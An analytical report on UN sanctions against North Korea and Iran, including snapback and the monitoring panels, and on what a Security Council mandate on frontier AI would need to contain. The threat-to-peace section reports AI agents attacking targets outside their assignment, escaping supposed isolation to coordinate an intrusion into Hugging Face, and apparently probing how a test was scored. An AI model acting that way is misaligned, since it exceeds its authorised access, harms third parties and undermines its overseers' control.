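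If the panel suspected a shipping firm of carrying banned coal, it could compare satellite images with port records, write to the governments involved and publish its findings. It could not fine the firm or seize a ship. The committee might add the firm to the sanctions list if no member objected, and states would then have to freeze the firm's assets under their own laws.

How fast states implement the sanctions varies by country. On 13 November 2026 the sanctions committee amended one entry on its list, and Mr. Sanctions' *Canada implements the UN’s DPRK sanctions update* (2026) reproduces a Canadian notice that the change took effect immediately under existing regulations. Other governments have to pass a new rule each time. Some governments were reluctant from the start. Argentina, for example, voted for Resolution 1718 but told the Council that it did not intend to legislate controls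 on dual-use material, which has both civilian and military uses.

China accounted for more than 90% of North Korea's recorded trade in the years after 2017. Most of the sanctions' economic effect therefore depended on enforcement by Chinese customs officers, and other countries, such as Canada, could do little to make up for lax enforcement in China.

### Warheads, trade and theft

North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017. The first test yielded less than one kiloton. Most outside estimates put the last above 100 kilotons, several times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

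North Korea's nuclear arsenal clearly grew after the strictest sanctions came into force. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the country had 10 to 20 warheads in January 2018 and about 50 in January 2025, with enough material for up to 40 more. The comparison is rough because the institute has changed its counting method since the first estimate. In April 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, put the arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads and said that North Korea had probably built another uranium enrichment plant, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

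The sanctions did reduce trade. KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, estimates that North Korean exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018, a drop of more than 90 per cent. Total trade fell from about $6.5 billion to $2.8 billion over the same period. It fell steeply again in 2020, but by then North Korea had closed its borders against COVID-19, so only 2018 and 2019 show the sanctions' effect reasonably clearly. Recorded trade had returned to about $2.7 billion by 2024, though none of these figures includes smuggling.

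Imports fell much less than exports. In 2018 North Korea's recorded imports were about ten times its recorded exports, so it must have had savings or income that the trade statistics did not include. The panel repeatedly reported that tankers were transferring fuel to North Korean ships at sea, beyond the annual cap, and that coal was leaving the country by similar means.

Theft has since become a large source of income. The Monitoring Team found that North Korean hackers stole $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The United States later put the 2025 total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). If that is right, North Korea stole almost as much in a year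 as it once earned from the exports it has lost, though it can't convert all of the stolen currency into cash. North Koreans also take remote computing jobs with foreign companies under false identities. The Council's trade bans were poorly suited to stopping either activity, since neither requires a ship or a border crossing.

### How often UN sanctions work

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of more than fifty scholars and practitioners, studied how effective the UN's targeted sanctions are in general. Such sanctions single out particular people, organisations or goods instead of cutting off all trade. The group divided 23 UN sanctions regimes since 1991 into 63 episodes, starting a new one when the Council's aims or measures changed significantly, and judged each episode against three possible purposes.

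| Purpose | What the sanctions are meant to do | Share of episodes judged effective |
|---|---|---|
| Coercing | Make the target change its behaviour | About 10 per cent |
| Constraining | Make the banned activity harder or more expensive | Just over a quarter |
| Signalling | Show the target and others that it has broken a norm | Just over a quarter |

An episode counted as effective only if the outcome was largely what the Council wanted and the sanctions had contributed to it noticeably. The second condition matters because the Council almost never uses sanctions alone. Most episodes also involved negotiations, national sanctions or military force. Without it, the Council's sanctions would have been credited with results that had other causes.

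The percentages are less exact than they look, because they rest on the researchers' judgement of how much sanctions contributed. The 63 episodes are also not independent, since they come from 23 regimes. The Council tends to impose sanctions when easier methods have failed, which lowers the success rate. The study, which the group published as a book in 2016, ended before the Council banned most of North Korea's exports, so it does not cover sanctions on that scale. Its ranking of the purposes is more reliable than the numbers. The Council has a better chance of making a forbidden programme slower and more expensive than of getting the government to give it up.

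### Whether sanctions slowed the programme

North Korea's offer at a summit in Hanoi in February 2019 is strong evidence that the sanctions slowed it down. It offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, if the United States agreed to lift the parts of five resolutions from 2016 and 2017 that affected the civilian economy. President Donald Trump refused because the offer left out other nuclear sites. North Korea is unlikely to have made sanctions relief its main request if the sanctions had not hurt. The weapons bans probably also forced it to buy parts through middlemen, at higher prices and with more delays.

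The usual reply is that sanctions can hurt the economy without slowing the weapons programme. The International Peace Institute points out that by the early 1980s North Korea had its own uranium, trained scientists and experience of running nuclear facilities. A programme like that needs few imports, and a government can protect it by shifting the economic losses onto the rest of the population. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Experts* describes a panel report from early 2019 which found that the nuclear and missile programmes "remain intact".

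North Korea's nuclear tests are weak evidence for or against sanctions. Critics take the three tests it carried out in 2016 and 2017, out of six in total, as proof that sanctions failed, but most of the economic sanctions came after those tests or in response to them. Supporters can point out that North Korea has not carried out a nuclear test since, but it had less need for one after the large explosion of 2017, and it announced a pause in April 2018 as part of its diplomacy with the United States and South Korea.

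Nobody knows how many warheads North Korea would have built without sanctions. They probably made the programme more expensive and let other governments offer relief in negotiations, but the 2019 summit ended without a deal. The Agreed Framework of 1994 did better on plutonium. The United States promised fuel oil and two reactors in exchange for a freeze, and the IAEA verified that North Korea produced no plutonium until the deal collapsed in 2002. But the United States concluded that North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment during the freeze.

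The case also suggests that timing matters. The Council imposed its toughest sanctions after North Korea had learned to build nuclear weapons. It would face a similar problem with AI if it waited for a disaster before acting, although sanctions on AI chips could have more effect on a country that cannot make its own.

### The vetoes of May 2022 and March 2024

The Council had said in Resolution 2397 that it would restrict oil further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one in March 2022, and the United States proposed cutting the annual limits to three million barrels of crude and 375,000 barrels of refined products. Thirteen members voted in favour on 26 May, but China and Russia vetoed the draft. These were the first vetoes of a resolution on North Korea since the sanctions began. The promise in Resolution 2397 had the same flaw as the Council's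 2013 promise on Syria, because carrying it out required another vote.

China and Russia argued that more pressure would not help and that sanctions were harming ordinary North Koreans. They had been asking the Council to ease some of the measures since 2019. Their relations with the United States had also become much worse, particularly over Ukraine, and North Korea was becoming useful to Russia. By late 2023 the United States and others were accusing North Korea of sending Russia shells and missiles for the war. Russia denied this. Buying them would violate the arms bans that Russia had voted for, and the panel was looking into the evidence.

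On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the annual renewal of the panel. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia had wanted the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions in return for the renewal. Its ambassador had told the Council as early as 2006 that sanctions should not continue indefinitely. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to smashing a security camera to avoid being caught. The panel closed on 30 April.

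Russia could end the panel but not the sanctions. The panel's mandate expired each year unless the Council renewed it, so one veto was enough to close it. The sanctions have no end date, unlike those in the Iran deal, and lifting them would need the consent of the United States, the United Kingdom and France. The duties in Resolutions 1718 to 2397 therefore still bind every UN member, including Russia, but the UN no longer has a dedicated team to investigate violations. The Council could avoid this in an AI mandate by authorizing inspectors for as long as the duties last, if the permanent members would accept that.

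### Monitoring from outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the panel's work. Three of them, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, are permanent members of the Council. The others are South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The team's steering committee first met in February 2025, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025). The team published a report on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia that May, and one on hacking and remote workers in October.

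The team can investigate Russia without Russian agreement, and it did so in its first report. But its findings are easier to dismiss as partisan than those of the old panel, which included a Russian and a Chinese expert. North Korea calls the team "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, according to The Standard's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*. Security Council Report notes that even some Council members seem to think the team lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate, and suggests that it add members and explain more about how it works. A coalition can replace some of the Council's monitoring, but it cannot oblige other states to cooperate.

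National sanctions have filled part of the gap. On 12 October 2026 the European Union listed three more people and four organisations, partly for helping North Korea to evade the UN measures. The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea* (2026) reports that ten European countries outside the EU adopted the same restrictions. On 28 October the United States announced sanctions on ten people and one organisation over remote-worker schemes. The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement* (2026) reports that the team's members and the EU urged all states that day, particularly the Security Council's permanent members, to enforce the Council's resolutions. North Korea replied three days later that sanctions and pressure would not affect its position as a nuclear-armed state.

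Russia and North Korea have grown closer. They signed a partnership treaty in 2024, and by July 2026 they had nearly finished the first road bridge between them. Ukraine's president alleged that month that Russia was preparing to receive another 30,000 North Korean troops.

The sanctions committee still does routine work, such as the amendment of 13 November, though it had no chair in August because of the wider dispute over Council appointments. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* lists a closed discussion of the committee's latest 90-day report among the Council's business for November 2026.

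## Iran: binding demands and the snapback of sanctions

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970, so it is not a holdout. Between 2006 and 2010, the Security Council nevertheless imposed duties on it that the treaty does not contain, most importantly a duty to stop enriching uranium. This is the closest precedent for a state that stays in an AI agreement but does something dangerous that the agreement allows. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave the Council a way to restore sanctions without the consent of Russia or China. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in 2025, but Russia and China do not accept the result.

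### From an IAEA finding to a Council order

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. The NPT does not ban enrichment, but it requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on their nuclear material.

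In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors later established that Iran had hidden nuclear work from them for about 18 years. In 2003 and again in 2004, Iran promised France, Germany and the United Kingdom that it would suspend enrichment work during negotiations. The IAEA's 35-member board of governors described the suspension as voluntary and not legally binding. Iran ended part of it in August 2005.

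On 24 September 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran's concealment amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. On 4 February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The agency can inspect and report, but it has few penalties of its own.

On 31 July 2006, the Council adopted Resolution 1696, which demanded that Iran suspend enrichment by the end of August. The preamble says the Council acted under Article 40 of the Charter, which covers provisional measures, to make the suspension "mandatory". Iran had been free to withdraw its earlier promise, but only the Council could lift this order. Iran kept enriching, and in December the Council adopted Resolution 1737, which repeated the order with the verb "decides" and imposed the first sanctions.

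| Resolution | Vote | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1696 (July 2006) | 14 to 1 (Qatar against) | Compulsory suspension of enrichment, without sanctions |
| 1737 (December 2006) | 15 to 0 | Ban on supplying sensitive nuclear and missile goods; asset freezes; sanctions committee |
| 1747 (March 2007) | 15 to 0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more names on the list |
| 1803 (March 2008) | 14 to 0 (Indonesia abstained) | Travel bans; wider limits on nuclear and missile goods |
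| 1835 (September 2008) | 15 to 0 | No new measures |
| 1929 (June 2010) | 12 to 2 (Brazil and Turkey against, Lebanon abstained) | Ban on selling Iran heavy weapons; ban on work on missiles able to carry nuclear weapons; panel of experts |

Brazil and Turkey opposed Resolution 1929 because they had just negotiated a deal for Iran to send some of its uranium abroad. All five permanent members voted for all six resolutions, which became important in 2015.

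None of the six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme explicitly found that it threatened the peace. In all but Resolution 1835, which only reaffirmed the earlier ones, the Council expressed concern about the risk of proliferation and then acted under Article 40 or 41. Critics see the missing finding as a legal gap. The usual reply is that the Council cannot use those articles without first finding a threat, so it must have done so implicitly.

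### The right to peaceful enrichment

Iran's main legal objection is that the Council punished it for exercising a right. Article IV of the NPT recognises the parties' "inalienable right" to develop the research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Iran takes this to include enrichment. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records Iran's ambassador making this argument and adding that nobody had ever proved the programme was not peaceful.

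Some governments reply that a state has this right only if it meets its treaty obligations. In Resolution 1887, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the Council noted that a party can be sure of the treaty's benefits only if it complies with its obligations. The Council also recalled the safeguards article in its paragraph on the right to peaceful use. This reply is not conclusive, because although Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, the NPT does not specify that a state loses its right to enrich after a breach.

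A stronger argument is that, under Article 103 of the Charter, Iran's duty to carry out Council decisions prevails even if the NPT gives Iran a full right to enrich. Iran's position is weaker than Libya's was in the Lockerbie case. The NPT permits enrichment but does not require it, so Iran could have stopped its centrifuges without breaking either the treaty or the Charter.

The demands on Iran are still open to the complaint that they are unfair, because Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all enrich uranium under safeguards and the Council has never told them to stop. The best defence of the difference is that Iran, unlike those countries, had hidden a programme from inspectors for 18 years.

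### What sanctions contributed to the 2015 deal

On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, to enrich it to no more than 3.67 per cent, and to accept much closer inspection. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, told the Council that the deal would remove two thirds of Iran's centrifuges and 98 per cent of its enriched uranium. The Council ended its earlier measures on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA verified Iran's first steps.

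The drop in Iran's oil exports is the best evidence that sanctions helped produce the deal. Exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, and the currency lost more than half its value. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on easing the country's isolation, and his government signed an interim nuclear agreement that November.

However, the Council never banned Iranian oil. Iran's oil sales fell mainly because of a European embargo and American penalties on banks and buyers. These sanctions probably did most of the economic damage, but the Council's resolutions made them easier to justify. Resolution 1929 noted a possible link between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear work, and Western governments could point to the resolutions when they asked reluctant countries to buy less Iranian oil.

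The enrichment record offers less evidence that sanctions worked. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges when the Council first ordered it to stop enriching, and about 19,000 by 2013. It began enriching to 20 per cent in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) credits UN and other sanctions with slowing the programme, but notes that Iran's ability to produce bomb material was still improving before the deal. Sabotage also slowed the programme. A computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges around 2010.

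The JCPOA also gave up the Council's central demand, made since 2006, that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. It let Iran continue within limits. American officials had signalled in secret talks that they might accept this, and Iran probably would not have agreed otherwise.

What happened after President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 suggests that pressure alone would not have been enough. Renewed American sanctions cut Iran's oil exports to well under a million barrels a day by the end of 2019, lower than in 2013. Iran responded by breaking the deal's limits, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The economic pressure was at least as severe as before, but the major powers were now divided, and Iran had just seen the United States take back the relief it had promised.

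### How snapback works

Western governments feared that if Iran cheated on the JCPOA, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, contains the solution in paragraphs 11 to 13:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". It needs no finding from the IAEA or a court.
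2. A thirty-day period begins. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on that resolution before the thirty days end.
4. If the resolution gets nine votes and no veto, the sanctions stay lifted.
5. If the Council does not adopt it, the six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
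6. If the notifying state reports in time that the problem is solved, the sanctions stay lifted whatever happened in the vote.

A permanent member normally uses its veto to stop sanctions, but under snapback the Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a veto brings the sanctions back. If the United Kingdom gives notice and then votes against continuing the relief, the sanctions return even if the other fourteen members, including Russia and China, vote to keep it. Germany could also start the process, but it has no veto and would need France, the United Kingdom or the United States to veto the resolution, unless the resolution received fewer than nine votes.

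Russia and China accepted a narrow limit on their veto. Snapback could revive only sanctions they had already voted for, and the resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Under paragraph 27, the deal sets no precedent for other states. Supporters of an AI agreement with a similar clause would have to persuade Russia and China to accept the same limit again.

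Snapback worked best as a threat, since a state that carried it out would probably end the deal it was trying to enforce. Paragraph 13 notes Iran's warning that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments.

### The failed American attempt of 2020

A UN embargo on arms sales to Iran was due to end in October 2020. On 14 August the Council voted on a US draft resolution to extend it. Only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted in favour. Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members abstained.

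Six days later the United States gave notice under Resolution 2231. It argued that paragraph 10 names it among the "JCPOA participants" and that no later resolution had removed it. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including France and the United Kingdom, rejected this argument because the United States had announced two years earlier that it was ending its participation.

Indonesia, the Council's president for August, saw no consensus for further action, and nobody put the required draft to a vote. The United States declared on 19 September that the sanctions had returned. The UN Secretary-General replied that he could not act while the matter was uncertain, so the UN did not restore the sanctions committee. The next American administration withdrew the notice in February 2021.

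The American reading of the text was arguable, but under the resolution no court or official decides who is a participant. The notice failed because almost the whole Council, and then the UN's staff, declined to act on it.

### The European notice and the votes of September 2025

By August 2025 the expiry date was two months away. In July, France, Germany and the United Kingdom had offered to extend the snapback deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium and returned to negotiations. They gave notice on 28 August. Their letter, which the UN published in French as *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025), cited evidence from IAEA reports that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, against a limit of 300, including 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. Iran had also stopped the extra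 inspections that the deal required.

China and Russia had already proposed extending the deal and Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections, and Russia argued that Iran had shown enough flexibility to deserve more time. France disagreed because Iran still had not accounted for its most highly enriched uranium.

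The Council voted on 19 September on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* gives the result as four in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against, and two abstentions (Guyana and South Korea). The draft fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without the three Western vetoes. Holding the vote on continuing relief still mattered, because Russia and China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to reimpose sanctions.

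On 26 September the Council rejected the six-month extension by the same count, with the same countries on each side. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* quotes Russia's ambassador as saying after the vote, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." The thirty days ended on the evening of 27 September, New York time, and UN staff notified all members that the six resolutions applied again.

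### Whether the return of sanctions is valid

Russia claims in Polyanskiy's *Letter dated 29 August 2025* (2025) that the Europeans' letter was not a valid notice because they skipped a stage of the dispute process. Paragraph 36 of the JCPOA provides for disputes to go to a joint commission of the participants before anyone complains to the Council. If the notice was invalid, the sanctions never returned, and Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 together with every duty it contained.

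The Europeans answer that they began the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, and that the European Union official who coordinated the deal publicly acknowledged this the same day. The commission met that February to follow up, and the participants had agreed to allow more time. Russia denies that the meetings counted as the formal procedure.

The wording of Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans even if Russia is right about 2020. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedures. Paragraph 11 requires the Council to act on a notice from a participant state, and does not make the notice depend on an earlier step. Russia would reply that the Council endorsed the deal as a package, so participants must follow paragraph 36 of the deal before they can use paragraph 11 of the resolution. That reading is possible, but it adds a condition to a paragraph that already sets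 out its other steps and their deadlines.

Russia also argues that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves, by going along with American sanctions after 2018 and by keeping restrictions in October 2023 that the deal required them to lift. This argument has some legal support, because the International Court of Justice held in its Namibia opinion that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims under the same relationship. The Europeans maintain that they kept to the deal's terms, and that Iran was already far outside its limits by 2023. This is probably the stronger of Russia's two arguments, because it does not depend on a disputed account of meetings in 2020. But Resolution 2231 does not limit the use of snapback to states that have complied with the deal.

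France, Germany and the United Kingdom's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) also cites the vote of 19 September as proof that most members thought Iran's conduct required sanctions. This overstates what the vote shows, because several of the nine, including Greece and Sierra Leone, used the meeting mainly to call for more diplomacy, and the Council was not voting on whether the notice was lawful.

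No court has ruled on the dispute, and the Council is unlikely to settle it. Russia and China would veto a resolution confirming that the sanctions are back, and the Western permanent members would veto one declaring the notice void. Each government therefore decides for itself whether the six resolutions are in force.

### A committee without a chair or investigators

The return of the sanctions also revived the committee that Resolution 1737 had created and authorised a new panel of experts. But snapback reversed the veto only as it applied to the sanctions themselves. Choosing a chair and approving experts still required agreement, and Russia and China withheld theirs. In September 2026 the committee had no chair and its panel had no members, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The Secretary-General had proposed experts,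 but the Council's members never approved them.

Russia and China have had less success keeping the subject off the agenda, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Dawn reported that when the United States scheduled a discussion of the committee in March 2026, they tried to block it and lost by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions. In June Russia told the Council again that the old sanctions had ended in 2015.

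On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate for a year. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China vetoed the draft, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. According to the Iranian news site Tabnak, China's deputy ambassador later told the General Assembly that the attempt to restore the sanctions was legally flawed and that the Europeans had not exhausted the deal's procedures for settling disputes.

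In *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, accepted that the panel would no longer operate but insisted that the sanctions still bound every UN member. The United States now wants an independent monitoring body outside the Council, modelled on the team of eleven governments that took over from the North Korea panel, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

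Governments that accept the snapback apply the sanctions under their own laws. The European Union restored its measures within two days of the deadline. According to Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2026), the United States and 40 other countries met in Prague in January 2026 to discuss implementation, and some asked for technical help.

Russia does not apply the restored resolutions. According to VOA, the United States accuses Russia of sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, a transfer that Resolution 1929 would forbid. Russia considers that embargo no longer in force. China's position matters more for Iran's economy because China buys most of Iran's oil, but those purchases are banned only by American and other national sanctions, not by the restored resolutions.

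### Inspections since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and further strikes followed in a new war that began in February 2026. The IAEA has not had access to the bombed sites since the first attacks. Before those attacks, it had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but it has been unable to verify what has happened to the material since.

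The agreement signed in Cairo did not restore normal inspections. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral since 2006, but the Council's permanent members no longer agreed on a response. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council the following month that granting access was Iran's "legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

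Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but no other facility. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA wrote that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes Grossi's suggestion to prepare gradually for the inspectors' return through small technical measures. The agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. Six days after the report, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

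## What an AI mandate would have to contain

When the Security Council acted against North Korea and Iran, it used the NPT to define what they had done wrong and relied on IAEA inspectors for much of the evidence. Frontier AI has no such treaty or inspectorate. A Chapter VII resolution on AI would therefore have to define the forbidden activity and appoint someone to check for it. The Council would first have to determine that the activity threatens the peace.

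### Whether frontier AI could be a threat to the peace

The Council has discussed AI repeatedly but has never determined that it poses a threat to the peace. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* lists what AI means for Article 39 among several matters that remain "underdeveloped".

Biological weapons are the easiest case. In Resolution 1540 the Council already treated their spread to non-state actors as a threat, so it would only need to find that an AI system can supply expertise that such groups lack. Anthropic (2026) stated in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

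The argument from cyber attacks has more direct evidence. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested an OpenAI model with its cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its assignment. An earlier model did so in 6.3 per cent.

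AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have also entered real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

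Loss of control would be the gravest ground for a determination and the hardest to prove. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an AI agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and argue that it would endanger every state, wherever it was built. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

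Opponents would reply that the threat is still a forecast, and that experts disagree about it. The 2026 intrusions happened during company tests and caused no known deaths. Ordinary criminal law and safety regulation could deal with them. The intrusions also came from leading American developers, whose government is a permanent member of the Council, so they are weak evidence that a state outside the agreement is the main danger.

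The reply is a good argument against declaring AI in general a threat, since most of its uses are harmless, but it is weaker against a narrower finding. Resolution 1540 was already based on a possible future danger, and the Ebola resolution on a danger that nobody intended. The Council would probably have the discretion to determine that uninspected training of the most capable systems threatens the peace, especially if it cited the risk of biological and cyber attacks. A determination based only on loss of control would be easier to challenge as speculation.

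### What Resolution 1540 already covers

Some AI may already come under Resolution 1540. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that an autonomous system counts as a "means of delivery" if it was designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, disagrees, arguing that AI improves delivery systems but is not itself a delivery system. The resolution's definition covers missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver these weapons. A drone built to spread a pathogen would therefore qualify with or without AI, but a general-purpose model would not.

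Punzi thinks the resolution excludes dual-use technology, and Nicolini thinks AI cannot be one of the "related materials" that states must control. Both probably overstate what the resolution leaves out. The definition of related materials includes technology on national control lists that "could be used" to develop the weapons. A government could therefore bring a biological design model under the existing export duties by listing it. But this covers only AI that is linked to those weapons and that a government has chosen to list. It would not stop a holdout from training a more capable general-purpose system.

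### A general duty on all states

A new resolution on the pattern of Resolution 1540 might have six main paragraphs, each beginning with "decides":

1. No state shall support a non-state actor that trains an AI system above the compute threshold without international inspection.
2. Every state shall adopt and enforce laws against such training, including attempts, assistance and financing.
3. Every state shall register large clusters of AI chips, protect advanced models from theft, and control chip exports and the rental of computing power.
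4. Every state shall require developers to contain their systems during tests and to report any escape or intrusion promptly.
5. A committee of the Council, with technical experts, shall receive reports and revise the threshold.
6. The resolution shall not alter the rights and obligations of parties to an AI agreement.

Resolution 1540 has no equivalent of the fourth paragraph. Its prohibitions mostly concern deliberate acts, such as buying or making a weapon. In the Hugging Face case no employee appears to have ordered the attack, so a law against deliberate hacking might not apply to the company, but a duty to contain the system would.

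"Trains" needs a broad definition. Scher and colleagues include any process that adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Otherwise a developer could download an existing model, improve it and claim that it had not trained a new one. Their draft sets a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models.

"Large clusters" is easier to define. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at computing capacity equal to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. That exempts nearly all private individuals but would cover many universities and small companies. Poorer states might need little more than a law and a customs check, because they have few such clusters to register.

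Protecting models from theft would be much harder than protecting uranium. As Nicolini points out, people can copy a model and send it abroad at almost no cost. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would find nothing missing. States would have to secure the computers that hold the models and watch for unusual transfers.

Responsibility is also harder to assign than with a shipment of centrifuge parts. A company registered in one country can rent chips in a second and employ engineers in a third. The resolution should place the duty on both the state where the chips are and the state where the company is based. If only the company's home state had the duty, a holdout with cheap electricity could host foreign developers without breaking the mandate.

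### Companies, licences and government laboratories

Under the definition in Resolution 1540, a private AI company is probably a non-state actor. A company does not act under a state's authority merely because no law forbids its work. A holdout would argue that its companies do act under its authority, and a formal licence would strengthen that argument considerably. If the Council copied the 1540 definition, State A, the imaginary holdout with large data centres, could issue its developer a one-page licence and claim that paragraphs 1 and 2 no longer applied. A defence contract might have the same effect.

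The Council could close this loophole by recognising only licences that require international inspection. A company with a weaker licence would still count as a non-state actor. But a government could avoid inspection by moving the work into a state laboratory, which neither paragraph would cover.

The mandate could instead drop the term "non-state actor" and cover "any person or body, public or private". A state could then no longer protect its developer by licensing or nationalising it. The rule would also apply to military and government laboratories in every UN member, including the Council's permanent members. States would have to accept much more than they did under Resolution 1540, which left state weapons programmes largely alone.

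### Setting the compute threshold and keeping it current

Training compute is the number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations, used to train a model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour it as a trigger because regulators can measure it before a system becomes dangerous. They accept that it is only a proxy for risk. Tests of a finished model measure its abilities more directly, but they can miss dangers nobody thought to look for.

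Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² operations and ban new runs above 10²⁴. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations. A Council threshold of 10²⁵ would therefore have covered a few dozen models at that time, while a threshold of 10²⁴ would also have covered models well below the frontier.

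A fixed computation threshold would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, so a threshold T would have to fall to T/3ⁿ after n years to keep covering the same level. The table starts from a threshold of 10²⁴ and assumes that a developer uses 16 H100 chips at half their theoretical speed.

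| Years since the Council set the threshold | Computation for the same ability | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
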